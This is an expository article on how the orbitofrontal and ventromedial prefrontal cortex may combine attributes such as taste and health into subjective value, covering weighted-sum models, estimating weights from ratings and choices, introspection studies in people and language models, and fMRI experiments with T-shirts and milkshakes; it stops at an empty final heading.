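# How the orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex combine attributes into value

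## Value, attributes, weights and the brain regions involved

The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) are neighbouring regions at the bottom of the frontal lobes, above the eyes. In humans and monkeys, activity in these regions changes with how much an individual wants a reward such as food, drink or money. Both regions are central to neuroeconomics, which Kable (2025) describes in *Neuroeconomics* as the study of decision-making using the combined theories and methods of economics, psychology and neuroscience.

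Models in this field often assume that a decision-maker gives each option a subjective value and then takes the option with the highest one. Subjective value means how much a particular person or animal wants an option, as measured through ratings, bids or choices. Some papers call it goal value or stimulus value. Vaidya and Fellows (2020) point out in *Under construction* that this assumption skips the step of converting an option, such as a frosted dessert, into a single number.

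Suppose a person has to choose between a slice of cake, which tastes better, and an apple, which is healthier. Taste and healthiness are attributes, features of an option that can make a person want it more or less. If each contributes to the value of the cake, it should be possible to say how much of that value came from taste and how much from healthiness. Researchers have tried to do this using behaviour, brain scans and recordings from single neurons. A similar question arises in AI safety about valence, Steven Byrnes's term for the signal that makes a thought motivating or demotivating.

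### The weighted-sum model

The simplest account of how attributes produce a value is a weighted sum:

V = w1·a1 + w2·a2 + ...

Here V is the subjective value of the option, a1 is its score on the first attribute, and w1 is the weight of that attribute, which is how much V changes when a1 rises by one unit. *The Computation of Stimulus Values in Simple Choice* (Rangel and Clithero, 2014) gives the same formula and applies it to an apple, whose attributes might include taste, calories and vitamins, and more abstract ones such as health and self-image.

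Suppose the person rates both foods from −2 to 2. The cake gets 2 for taste and −2 for health, and the apple gets 1 for taste and 2 for health. With a weight of 0.6 for taste and 0.1 for health, the cake scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.0 and the apple scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, so the person takes the cake. If the health weight rises to 0.4, perhaps after a visit to the doctor, the cake scores 0.4 and the apple 1.4, so the person takes the apple. The foods score equally, at 0.9, when the health weight is 0.15.

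Only a weight changed in this example, but a different rating can have the same effect. Another person with the original weights who rates the apple's taste at 2 would value the apple at 1.4 and also choose it over the cake. Rangel and Clithero treat the weight and the perception of the attribute as separate sources of difference between people. Seeing someone pick the apple does not reveal which is responsible. They add that an attribute can influence a choice only to the extent that the brain considers it at that moment. A person who never thinks about health in the café will behave as though its weight were zero.

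One argument for the model is that people can easily judge items they have never encountered. In a rival account, the brain learns each item's value through repeated experience, stores it, and retrieves it at the time of choice. Rangel and Clithero accept that this probably happens when someone keeps facing the same few items, but it cannot explain how a traveller judges an unfamiliar fruit. Summing over attributes can explain this, because the traveller already knows the fruit's sweetness and texture from other foods.

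The model also makes the strong assumption that one more point of healthiness adds the same value to a delicious food as to a bland one. If a particular combination of attributes has a value of its own, which researchers call configural value, summing the separate attributes will miss it.

### Three claims that need different evidence

A successful weighted-sum model can support three claims, each stronger than the last: that people choose as if they added up attributes, that brain activity correlates with the sum, and that neurons compute the sum and the brain uses it to choose. Papers do not always distinguish between these claims.

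The "as if" wording goes back to the economist Milton Friedman, who in 1953 compared economic agents to an expert billiards player who makes shots as if he had mastered geometry, though he may know none. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, use this comparison to argue that a value function can describe choices without existing anywhere in the brain. They also point to procedures that need no values, such as the "priority heuristic", in which a person compares the options on one dimension and moves on to the next only if the first doesn't settle the choice.

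Even when a weighted sum predicts every choice, the person could be weighing the differences between the foods on each attribute, without forming a total for either food. This is called attribute-wise comparison. The cake scores 1 point higher than the apple on taste and 4 points lower on health, so the weighted difference is 0.6 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.2, which equals the difference between their totals, 1.0 and 0.8. In the linear case, both methods lead to the same choice.

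Brain recordings can help here, but many things correlate with value, because a good option attracts attention, raises arousal and prepares the body to act. Rangel and Clithero cite a 2003 study in which Roesch and Olson found that electrical activity in neck and jaw muscles correlated with value during a simple choice task. So without further controls, a correlation with value does not show that a brain region represents value.

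Showing that neurons compute the sum and that the brain uses it would require still more evidence. Researchers would have to find signals for the attributes and for the total, and then show that disturbing the signal for the total changes choices as the model predicts.

Researchers dispute how far the existing recordings go towards this. In *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, Shi, Ballesta and colleagues (2022) start from an old problem of circularity. Choices supposedly maximise value, but value can be measured in behaviour only through choices. They regard neurons whose firing rates vary linearly with behavioural values as powerful evidence that choosing involves computing values, and as a possible way out of the circle. Hayden and Niv reply to this kind of argument that a so-called value signal may instead reflect attention, vigour or an action plan.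 Their objection has some force, because a neural measure can break the circle only after researchers have ruled out these alternatives for the neurons in question.

### Where the regions lie

The OFC is named after the orbits, or eye sockets, which it lies above. It has a medial part near the midline of the brain and a lateral part further out. The vmPFC is the lower middle part of the frontal lobe, and in many papers it overlaps the medial OFC. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC) is some distance from both, on the upper, outer surface of the frontal lobe. Researchers link it to working memory and to following goals. Vaidya and Fellows conclude from scans and from patients with brain damage that the lateral prefrontal cortex, which includes the dlPFC, helps select the attributes that matter for the current goal.

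The boundary of the vmPFC varies between papers. Anatomists divide the cortex into numbered areas according to the arrangement of its cells, but the same area can have different names in different papers. Rolls (2023), in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, assigns areas 11 and 13 to the medial OFC, area 12 to the lateral OFC, and area 14 with parts of area 10 to the vmPFC. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, call areas 11 and 13 central OFC and area 14 medial OFC. Lopez-Persem, Verhagen and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, include areas 25 and 32 in the vmPFC, whereas Rolls counts both as anterior cingulate cortex. Rangel and Clithero describe a 2007 experiment as a vmPFC finding and note that the original paper used the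 label medial OFC.

Bhanji, Smith and Delgado (2016), in *A Brief Anatomical Sketch of Human Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, attribute the confusion partly to the need to name sub-regions within a larger zone, and partly to methods with poor spatial precision, such as human imaging and the study of natural brain damage.

Differences in anatomy between people make the problem worse. Lopez-Persem and colleagues traced the folds of this region in 57 people. Two main grooves were present in all 114 hemispheres, but a third appeared in only 64% of them and a fourth in 44%. The pattern of folds also affected where activity peaked in the default mode network, a set of regions that is active at rest. The study did not test value signals, but its findings imply that averaging many brains in one standard space can blur value signals whose locations differ from person to person.

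Human imaging studies tend to find value signals closer to the midline than recordings from monkeys do. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai call the reasons unclear but suggest several possibilities. The regions may not correspond exactly across species, monkeys usually train for a long time before a recording, and the scanner signal from central OFC is often weak or distorted. Because of this signal problem, they advise caution when a human study finds nothing in central OFC.

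### How researchers measure value and brain activity

The most direct measure of subjective value is a rating. Participants see a food and report, on a fixed scale, how much they would like to have it. Ratings are easy to collect, but there is no penalty for answering carelessly.

Many laboratories therefore use an auction that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak introduced in 1964. A participant bids for a snack, and a random draw sets the price. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the participant buys the snack at the price drawn, not the bid. Otherwise there is no sale. If the snack is worth $2 to the participant, a bid of $3 only adds the risk of paying, say, $2.70 for it, and a bid of $1 risks missing a sale at $1.50. Motoki and Suzuki (2020) explain in *Extrinsic Factors Underlying Food Valuation in the Human Brain* that the best strategy is always to bid as close as possible to the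 true value.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. Its time resolution is on the order of seconds, and each measurement point, or voxel, covers a very large number of neurons. To look for value, researchers run a regression at each voxel. They model the signal as the sum of a constant, a coefficient times the value on that trial, other variables and noise, then test whether the coefficient differs from zero. In the 2007 experiment, which Rangel and Clithero describe, Plassmann and colleagues had hungry participants bid on snacks in the scanner. Activity in the vmPFC and the right dlPFC correlated with the bids. On some trials, the experimenters told participants what to bid, which helped separate valuation from a simple reaction to the sight of food.

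Another control separates value from salience, which is how important or attention-grabbing an item is. Delicious and disgusting foods are both salient, so a salience signal should be high for both and low for neutral foods, while a value signal should increase from disgusting to neutral to delicious. Litt and colleagues tested this in 2011 using foods that people liked or disliked. Activity in the vmPFC varied with value, while activity in several other regions, including the insula, varied with salience.

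Regression at a single voxel can miss information that lies in the joint pattern across many voxels. In pattern decoding, researchers train a classifier on these patterns and test whether it can predict some property of an option on new trials. Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, had participants choose between a safe option and a lottery, which they either saw or heard. A classifier trained on the visual trials could predict value on the auditory trials, and vice versa. Successful decoding shows that the signal contains the information, but does not show that the brain uses it.

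In single-neuron recording, researchers place fine electrodes in the brain, usually a monkey's, and count the electrical impulses of individual cells. Unlike fMRI, this method can track single cells millisecond by millisecond, but it samples only a small number of neurons at sites the experimenter chooses.

Finally, evidence accumulation models describe how values turn into a choice over time. In the version that Rangel and Clithero present, adapted here to the two foods, a running tally R starts at zero and changes at each instant:

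R(t+1) = R(t) + θ·(V_cake − V_apple) + noise

The constant θ sets how fast R drifts. If R reaches an upper barrier the person takes the cake, and if it reaches a lower barrier the person takes the apple. With the health weight at 0.1, the gap in value is only 0.2, so R drifts slowly and noise will often carry it to the wrong barrier. With the weight at 0.4, the gap is 1.0 in favour of the apple, so the drift is five times as steep and the model predicts faster and more consistent choices. Response times therefore give information about the size of a value difference beyond what can be inferred from the choice alone.

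### A common currency, and the juice recordings

Adding taste to health, or comparing a cake with a concert ticket, only makes sense if both are converted to the same units. Many neuroeconomists have proposed that the brain does this with a common currency, a single scale on which it places the value of any good. In the strict sense that Hayden and Niv give the term, such a value is one number that does not depend on what else is on offer. Levy and Glimcher (2012), in *The root of all value*, reviewed the imaging evidence and concluded that a few brain areas appear to use such a scale, chiefly a part of the vmPFC. In one of the studies behind this view, Chib and colleagues (2009) asked people to choose among snacks, money and trinkets from a university bookshop, and found that activity in the same part of the vmPFC correlated with the value of all three.

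Hayden and Niv doubt that people normally work this way. They mention shoppers who take so long to choose a brand of tuna that their time is worth far more than any money they save. This should not happen if time and money were on one scale. The example is suggestive at best, since people could have a common scale and still not use it when shopping.

The best-known neural evidence for the idea comes from recordings in the OFC of thirsty monkeys choosing between two juices, published in 2006 by Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad of Harvard Medical School. Coloured squares on a screen showed the offers. Their colour indicated the type of juice and their number the amount, and the monkey chose with an eye movement. Amounts and positions varied from trial to trial. Padoa-Schioppa explained the motivation in Harvard Gazette's *Attention shoppers* (2006): scientists already knew of neurons that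 respond to separate attributes such as quantity, colour and taste, but to choose, an animal has to combine them into a value for each item.

Researchers measured value from the monkeys' choices. If an animal prefers juice A when the amounts are equal, the experimenter can raise the amount of B until the animal picks each option half the time. In one session this happened at 2.5 units of B for 1 unit of A, so a unit of A was worth 2.5 units of B to that animal on that day. In practice, researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the share of B choices at each ratio of amounts and read off the point of indifference, as Shi and colleagues did in later experiments.

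Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found three groups of cells in the central OFC, in and around area 13. "Offer value" cells followed the value of one of the two juices. "Chosen value" cells followed the value of whichever juice the animal chose, so 2 units of A and 5 units of B should produce about the same response. "Taste" cells signalled which juice the animal had chosen, regardless of amount. According to Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, these variables explained the activity significantly better than many others tested, including total value and value difference. The responses did not depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, which suggests that the cells encode the value of goods rather than movements.

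Rangel and Clithero note that the experimenters did not control which juice the monkeys attended to, so some "chosen value" responses could reflect a comparison weighted towards the attended juice. Later work by Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found that cells for one juice responded the same way whatever the alternative was, as a common currency requires. But two other studies showed that OFC neurons adapt to the range of values on offer, so the same firing rate represents different values in different settings. Some recent recordings also suggest that options are compared attribute by attribute.

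These recordings are good evidence that OFC activity reflects different juices on one scale, but much weaker evidence that the brain reaches a value by adding weighted attributes, as the cake example supposes. Juice type and amount are both attributes, and the animals' valuations multiplied them, so three units of A were worth 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 units of B. If the better flavour added a fixed bonus instead, even the smallest drop of A would carry the full bonus. A logarithm turns the product into a sum, and Shi and colleagues use the logarithm of the quantity ratio when they model choices, but the neurons' activity varied roughly linearly with value itself.

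## Choosing attributes and estimating their weights from choices

The cake example used invented weights for taste and health. To estimate a real person's weights, researchers list the attributes that might matter and have the person rate each option on each attribute, separately from the overall judgement. They then use regression to find the weights that best predict the person's overall ratings, bids or choices from the attribute ratings.

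Economists have long used the idea behind this method. Lancaster (1966), in *A New Approach to Consumer Theory*, proposed that people want goods for their characteristics. Someone buying a meal, for example, wants its flavour and nourishment. Wierenga (1984), in *Empirical test of the Lancaster characteristics model*, describes a product in this theory as a bundle of characteristics and links the theory directly to the multi-attribute models that consumer researchers had developed from behavioural science.

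### Listing and rating the attributes

The method does not determine which attributes to include, so researchers rely on earlier studies, surveys and their own judgement. *Omnivores, Flexitarians, Vegetarians, and Vegans Attach Different Importance to Eleven Motives*, a 2026 survey of 5,111 UK adults, suggests candidates for food. Tastiness ranked first, followed by healthiness, freshness and price. It was about 1.8 times as important as either healthiness or freshness, and 2.3 times as important as price. Respondents stated these importances, which may differ from the weights behind their choices. Still, the results suggest that an experiment on taste and health alone omits at least one attribute, freshness, that matters about as much as health.

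Lee and Hare (2023) provide a typical example of the rating step in *Value certainty and choice confidence are multidimensional constructs that guide decision-making*. They showed 107 people pictures of 100 snack foods. In one block, participants answered "How much would you want this as a frequent snack?" on a sliding scale. In two other blocks, they rated how pleasurable and how nutritious each food was. Each block covered all the foods, and the order of the blocks varied between people. If participants answered all three questions about a food together, someone who had just given it a high overall rating might raise its pleasure rating to match, and the regression would overstate the weight of pleasure.

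The same procedure works for other goods and attributes, such as the look of a T-shirt and the meaning of the word printed on it, or the nutrients in a food.

### Recovering the weights

For overall ratings, the standard tool is linear regression:

V = c + w1·taste + w2·health + error

The regression chooses the constant c and the two weights that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Suppose one person rates four foods on scales from −2 to 2:

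| Food | Taste | Health | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 2 | −2 | 1.1 |
| Apple | 1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Raw kale | −1 | 2 | −0.2 |
| Stale doughnut | −2 | −2 | −1.5 |

In this table every column averages zero and taste is uncorrelated with health, so each weight can be calculated separately by hand. The products of the taste scores and the overall ratings add up to 2.2 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 3.0 = 6.0. Dividing by the sum of the squared taste scores, which is 10, gives a taste weight of 0.6. For health, the products add up to 1.6 and the squares to 16, so the weight is 0.1. With these weights the model predicts ratings of 1.0, 0.8, −0.4 and −1.4, all within 0.2 of the actual ones. When the attributes are correlated, the weights have to be calculated together, which software does.

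In their real data, Lee and Hare found weights of 0.78 for pleasure and 0.14 for nutrition. Together the two attributes explained 68% of the variance in overall ratings. If bids replace overall ratings in the regression, the weights are in dollars per rating point.

Choices need a different form, because a choice has only two outcomes. Logistic regression models the probability p that the person picks the first of two foods:

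ln(p / (1 − p)) = b1·(difference in taste) + b2·(difference in health)

Suppose the same person picks the apple over the kale 92 times out of 100. The apple is 2 points higher on taste and equal on health, so 2·b1 = ln(92/8) = 2.44, and b1 is 1.22. The person also picks the cake over the apple 60 times out of 100. The cake is 1 point higher on taste and 4 points lower on health, so b1 − 4·b2 = ln(60/40) = 0.41, and b2 is 0.20.

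Taste again counts about six times as much as health, but both weights are twice as large as before because logistic weights also reflect how consistently a person chooses. Someone with the same priorities who chose more erratically would have smaller weights for both attributes. Researchers must therefore check for differences in consistency before comparing these weights between people or conditions. *Understanding the influence of physical resources and social supports*, a 2020 experiment on the snacks parents provide, compared weights between two conditions directly because the factor relating their scales was 0.95, close to one.

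### What can distort a weight

The size of a weight depends on the units of its attribute. If the health scores in the table ran from −1 to 1 instead of −2 to 2, every score would be half as large and the health weight would double to 0.2, so health would contribute the same amount to each food's value. A larger weight therefore indicates a more important attribute only if the scales are comparable, which is why Lee and Hare converted all their ratings to a common range before the analysis.

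Another way around the problem is to measure how much value changes between the worst and best level of each attribute, then divide that change by the sum of the changes for all attributes. *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) did this for choices between homes. The resulting weights don't depend on the units, but they still depend on the range of levels in the experiment. If every home costs nearly the same, price will seem unimportant even for a buyer with little money.

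Correlated attributes cause a harder problem. If people gave every food the same score for sweetness as for taste, weights of 0.6 and 0 would fit as well as 0.3 and 0.3, and the researcher could not tell which was right. Real attributes overlap less than this, but often still substantially. In Lee and Hare's data, pleasure alone explained 63% of the variance in overall ratings and nutrition alone explained 27%. If the two were independent, together they would have explained about 90%, but they explained only 68%. Roughly 22 percentage points could therefore be credited to either attribute. Wide margins of error on the weights are a warning sign, as are weights that change a lot when the researcher drops a few foods. The best remedy is to choose options in which the attributes vary independently, as in the table above. This is easy with descriptions of imaginary homes but difficult with real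 snacks.

Noise in the ratings also distorts weights. A rating's reliability is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between the options rather than random error. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, regard 0.4 as fairly typical for a single question in psychology. With one attribute, the regression weight equals the covariance between the rating and the value, divided by the variance of the rating. Random noise leaves the covariance unchanged on average but increases the variance. At a reliability of 0.5, the variance is twice what it would be without noise, so a true weight of 0.6 appears as 0.3.

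When two attributes are correlated, noise in one can also make the other appear to affect value when it does not. Suppose taste and health have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5, and only taste affects value, with a weight of 0.6. If the health ratings are perfect but the taste ratings have a reliability of 0.5, the regression will on average give taste a weight of 0.26 and health a weight of 0.17. Health gets a weight because it carries information about taste that the noisy taste ratings miss.

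Westfall and Yarkoni demonstrated the effect by simulating a summer in which hot weather increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the link between sales and deaths. But when they controlled for people's noisy ratings of the heat instead, a false link remained in 92% of 10,000 simulations. Larger samples make such errors more likely, because they make the misplaced weight easier to detect. A small but statistically significant weight, such as the 0.14 for nutrition, could therefore include some weight that belongs to pleasure. Having people rate each food twice helps, because the agreement between the two ratings gives an estimate of reliability. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which include measurement error explicitly.

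An attribute that is missing from the list has a similar effect, even when the ratings are perfect. Its influence passes to whatever correlates with it:

estimated taste weight = true taste weight + (weight of the missing attribute × its average rise per point of taste)

If the true weights are 0.6 for taste and 0.3 for freshness, and foods that are one point tastier are on average half a point fresher, a regression that leaves out freshness will estimate the taste weight as 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75. The fitted model may show no sign of this error, which becomes visible only when someone measures freshness, adds it to the regression and sees the taste weight fall.

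### Testing the weights on new choices

A regression with many attributes and few choices will partly fit chance patterns in the data. To guard against this, researchers estimate the weights from some of the items or choices and test them on the rest.

Cash and Oppenheimer ran such a test with 239 people, who each made 14 choices among three imaginary homes and another 14 a day or two later. Weights fitted to the first day's choices predicted 93% of those choices but only 84% of the second day's. Guessing would get 33% right. The drop probably reflects both overfitting and real inconsistency in people's choices.

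The 84% accuracy on new choices is only limited evidence that the fitted weights are right. The weights were much less stable than the predictions, with an average correlation of only 0.47 between the two days. Cash and Oppenheimer also asked people to state their own weights, which had an average correlation of about 0.5 with the fitted ones. Yet the two sets predicted different choices only 16% of the time. Quite different weights can lead to mostly the same choices, because in many pairs or triples one option is better on most of the attributes that matter.

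Predicting choices well does not show that the brain uses the attributes in the model. A model that includes calories may predict choices well because calories correlate with sweetness, and the brain may respond only to sweetness. Good prediction also does not show that the brain computes a total for each option, because comparing options attribute by attribute with the same weights predicts the same choices.

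The person may also be using a simpler rule than a weighted sum. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, fitted a graded weighted sum and five simplified rules to each participant's choices. The weighted sum best described only 40% of participants. Some of the others relied on a single attribute, while others counted the attributes on which each option was better, ignoring the size of the differences. This counting rule assigns no value to an option on its own. Adding interaction terms to the regression can capture some departures from a plain sum, but it also adds weights to estimate.

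### Whether people know their own weights

Psychologists have long doubted that people can accurately report their own weights. If people could, much of this statistical work would be unnecessary. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that people gave inaccurate accounts of what had influenced their judgements and choices, including which socks to buy. Other early studies compared stated weights with regression weights, but Morris and colleagues argue that these studies underestimated people's self-knowledge by assuming that everyone used a full weighted sum.

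In their own experiments, Morris and colleagues recruited about 300 US adults per study. Each participant made 100 choices between two options described by nine attributes. Two studies used imaginary homes to rent. A third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. Afterwards, participants stated how much they had cared about each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights fitted to their choices.

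The correlation within each person averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the participants in the home studies had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. When 147 decision scientists read a description of the home task, they predicted an average of only 0.44. Participants were worse at identifying the rule they had used. Between 35% and 47% did so correctly, compared with 17% expected by chance.

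Participants might have inferred their weights from memories of their choices, without direct insight. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers did fairly well, but their average correlations were lower than the participants' own, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, even though the participants were not paid for accuracy. This suggests that people have some private knowledge of their weights. The researchers acknowledge that this knowledge could still come from memories of earlier choices or from people's beliefs about themselves.

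The correlation in Cash and Oppenheimer's study was much lower, at about 0.5, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Morris and colleagues correlated the nine weights within each person, whereas Cash and Oppenheimer correlated each attribute's weights across people. Cash and Oppenheimer also had only 14 choices per person, so their fitted weights were noisy. When they simulated people who followed their stated weights perfectly, the correlation reached only 0.59 to 0.65, so the practical maximum for real participants was well below 1.

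Results for food are less encouraging. In an undergraduate thesis, *What You Bring to the Table*, Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes and then rank the attributes. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that mattered most in their choices, when guessing would give about 11%. Some of the mismatch could come from errors in the fitted weights, because 27 choices are very few for estimating nine weights. Morris and colleagues found in simulations that they needed many choices, and settled on 100. Another possible reason is that people don't see the attributes of food listed in a table in everyday eating, and Morris and colleagues suspect that people are less aware of attributes that are not spelled out.

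In all the human studies, nobody knows the true weights. Language models partly solve this problem, because researchers can train a model to choose according to weights they have set. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on the choices of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each character had five random weights that never appeared in the training text. Weights fitted to the model's new choices had a correlation of 0.84 with the ones the researchers had set, so both the training and the regression worked well. The weights the model reported had a correlation of 0.54 with the fitted ones, which rose to 0.74 after training on examples of accurate reports. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) cautions that such a model may be retrieving a stored fact about its preferences rather than observing its own decision process.

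A system can also choose by a set of weights without being able to report them accurately. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) gave an open model similar training and tested it at different stages. At an early stage, its choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights behind its choices. The correlation for its reports rose to 0.83 later in training, although the researchers never trained the model to report its weights. These results do not transfer directly to people, but they are a reason to check stated weights against choices before relying on them.

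## Testing whether one brain signal carries several attributes

Weights fitted to ratings or choices describe a person's behavior, which several brain processes could produce. If the brain adds up weighted attributes, some region should carry the total. A candidate region must pass three tests. Its activity must vary with the overall value of an option. It must also vary with each attribute when the others are held constant, because a region that tracks only taste will still correlate with the value of food in anyone who cares mostly about taste. Finally, it must track an attribute only when the person can perceive it. If someone doesn't know what a snack contains, its healthiness should not affect the signal.

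### T-shirts with and without a meaning

Lim, O'Doherty and Rangel (2013), in *Stimulus Value Signals in Ventromedial PFC Reflect the Integration of Attribute Value*, built an experiment that allowed all three tests. They needed a product with two attributes that varied independently, and a way to hide one of them, so they used grey T-shirts, each printed with a Korean word. The two attributes were the word's meaning and its appearance, which depended on the colour and font. None of the 36 participants knew any Korean.

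On the first day, participants rated how much they liked the look of each printed word. Separately, they rated the meanings of the English translations, which ranged from "despair" to "hope" and always appeared in the same plain type. The average correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.01, so the regression could separate the effects of the two attributes.

Over the next two days, participants played a multiple-choice game with 60 of the Korean words. They saw every word equally often but got feedback on only half of them. By the end they knew the meanings of those 30 words and were still guessing at the others. On the fourth day they lay in an fMRI scanner, looked at each shirt for two seconds and rated how much they would like to own it. The researchers later posted each of them a shirt from a randomly chosen trial, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

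Regressing these overall ratings on the earlier attribute ratings gave an average weight of 0.66 for meaning and 0.17 for appearance. Leaving out the constant, a shirt with a well-liked word (1 for meaning) in ugly lettering (−1 for appearance) would score 0.66 − 0.17 = 0.49. For a participant who had not learned the word, the same shirt would score −0.17. The weight of appearance was about the same whether or not participants knew the words, as a weighted sum predicts. The true weight of appearance is probably higher than 0.17, because participants rated appearance less consistently than meaning, and inconsistent ratings bias the estimated weight towards zero.

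The regression also included an interaction term, which would be positive if good lettering added more to a pleasant word than to an unpleasant one. Its average was 0.06, which Lim and colleagues report as not significant. But the standard deviation across the 36 participants was 0.17, so the average was about two standard errors above zero. The data fit a simple sum well but don't rule out a small interaction.

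### What each region tracked

Activity in the vmPFC passed all three tests. It correlated with the overall value of the shirts whether or not participants knew the word, and the signal was about equally strong in both cases. Activity in the same area also varied with the ratings of appearance in both cases, but with the ratings of meaning only when participants knew the word.

Lim and colleagues also expected to find the value of each attribute in a region that specialises in processing it. For appearance, they looked at the fusiform gyrus, a strip on the underside of the brain that responds to visual form, including that of written words. For meaning, they looked at the posterior superior temporal gyrus, towards the back of the side of the brain. On the left, this region is closely tied to understanding language. They used a separate memory task in the scanner to help locate the relevant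 parts of both regions.

Activity in the right fusiform gyrus rose with the value of the lettering but not the meaning, while activity in the left posterior superior temporal gyrus rose with the value of the meaning but not the lettering. Neither result looks like an effect of salience, because activity rose steadily from disliked to neutral to liked.

The evidence that each region tracks only one attribute is weaker. In the temporal region, the response to meaning was significant and the response to appearance was not, but a direct comparison found no significant difference between the two, possibly because the appearance ratings were noisier. In the right fusiform gyrus, the difference was significant, but only on a one-tailed test. The fusiform signal should also have been present when participants didn't know the word, since they could still see the lettering, but it was not significant.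 Lim and colleagues suggest, after the fact, that participants paid less attention to shirts with unfamiliar words.

### What the connectivity analysis can show

If the two specialised regions supply attribute values to the vmPFC, their activity should be linked to vmPFC activity while a person evaluates a shirt. Lim and colleagues tested this with a psychophysiological interaction analysis, which measures whether the correlation between two regions becomes stronger under particular task conditions. The fusiform gyrus was coupled with the vmPFC whether or not participants knew the word, while the temporal region was coupled with it only when they did. This would be expected if the brain always uses appearance and also uses meaning when it is available.

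Two regions that both track the value of a word will correlate for that reason alone, so the analysis controlled for the attribute ratings. This makes the coupling more convincing, but what remains is in fluctuations that the ratings do not explain. It shows that the regions were more closely linked during evaluation, without showing that the value of the meaning passed between them.

The analysis also cannot establish which region influences the other. The scanner took one image of the brain every 2.75 seconds, far too slow to see which region became active first, and a third region could have driven both. Lim and colleagues argue against the simplest kind of feedback, in which the vmPFC sends the overall value back to the specialised regions. Each of those regions should then track overall value, but they found that each tracked its own attribute. They concede that their data would fit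 more selective feedback, in which some vmPFC neurons send back only the value of the meaning and others only the value of the lettering.

### Bundles and indifference curves

A stricter test is whether a region's activity reflects the same trade-off between attributes as the person's choices. Economists describe such trade-offs with indifference curves, each of which joins all the combinations of two things that a person likes equally. Suppose someone is equally happy with 2 ml of a fatty milkshake and 8 ml of a sugary one, with 4 ml of each, or with 8 ml of the fatty one and 2 ml of the sugary one. These three bundles lie on one curve, and any bundle the person prefers to them lies on a higher curve.

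A signal for overall value should stay constant along a curve and change from one curve to the next. Along this curve, a signal for the amount of fatty milkshake would rise as the amount increases from 2 to 4 to 8 ml, and a signal for total volume would fall and then rise as the volume goes from 10 to 8 to 10 ml.

The curve's shape also shows that this person values a mixture more than a weighted sum of the two amounts would predict. If value were a weighted sum, every indifference curve would be a straight line, and the line from the first bundle to the last would pass through 5 ml of each. This person values just 4 ml of each as much as either of those bundles.

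*Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options* (Seak, Volkmann and colleagues, 2021), from Wolfram Schultz's group at Cambridge, used this approach with real milkshakes. One was mostly double cream with no sugar, and the other was skimmed milk with 10% sugar. Before scanning, each of the 24 participants made 504 choices between bundles. The researchers started with 2, 5 or 8 ml of the sugary milkshake alone, added some of the fatty one, and found how much of the sugary one the person would give up in exchange. This gave three curves, each with five equally attractive bundles. Most of the curves bent inwards, as in the example, and some were close to straight.

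In the scanner, participants saw these 15 bundles one at a time, 24 times each. After half of the trials, they bid for the bundle they had just seen, with a new 20 pence for each bid, under the auction rules that laboratories use for snacks. The bids confirmed the curves: they rose from one curve to the next but showed no trend along a curve.

Activity in the striatum, the midbrain and a medial part of the OFC was higher for bundles on higher curves and did not change detectably along a curve. The striatum and midbrain, deep in the brain, are central to reward and learning. The researchers also compared pairs in which the preferred bundle contained less of one milkshake. A region that tracked only that milkshake would have responded more strongly to the other bundle. The OFC and striatum still responded more strongly to the preferred bundle, while the midbrain showed only a tendency to do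 so in the follow-up analysis.

The flat response along each curve is weaker evidence than it seems, because it partly results from how the regions were chosen. Seak and colleagues searched for regions where activity differed between curves, then excluded any where it changed significantly along them. A follow-up analysis, which chose the location for each participant from the data of the other 23, also found no significant change along the curves. But with 24 participants, it could easily have missed a small change.

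The vmPFC did not show this pattern while participants looked at the bundles, but its activity followed the size of their bids during bidding. This is somewhat at odds with the T-shirt experiment, where the vmPFC carried the total as soon as the shirt appeared. One difference is that participants had to rate every shirt, whereas half of the milkshake trials ended without a response.

Another possible reason is that the vmPFC responds more weakly to bundles. Cross, Webb and O'Doherty (2025), in *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, scanned only 14 people but collected more than 900 trials from each. Participants bid on single foods and household goods, and on pairs of them. A pair was usually worth less than the sum of its parts. Its fitted value was $0.83 plus 0.73 times the sum of the two separate bids, so two $5 items were worth about $8.13 together. Activity in the vmPFC tracked the value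 of both single items and pairs, but it rose less per dollar for pairs. Cross and colleagues conclude that the brain rescales value according to the type of option, and suggest that the weaker response to bundles made their value signals hard to find. If they are right, researchers cannot convert the size of a value signal into a weight without knowing which scale the brain is using.

### The mixed-voxel problem

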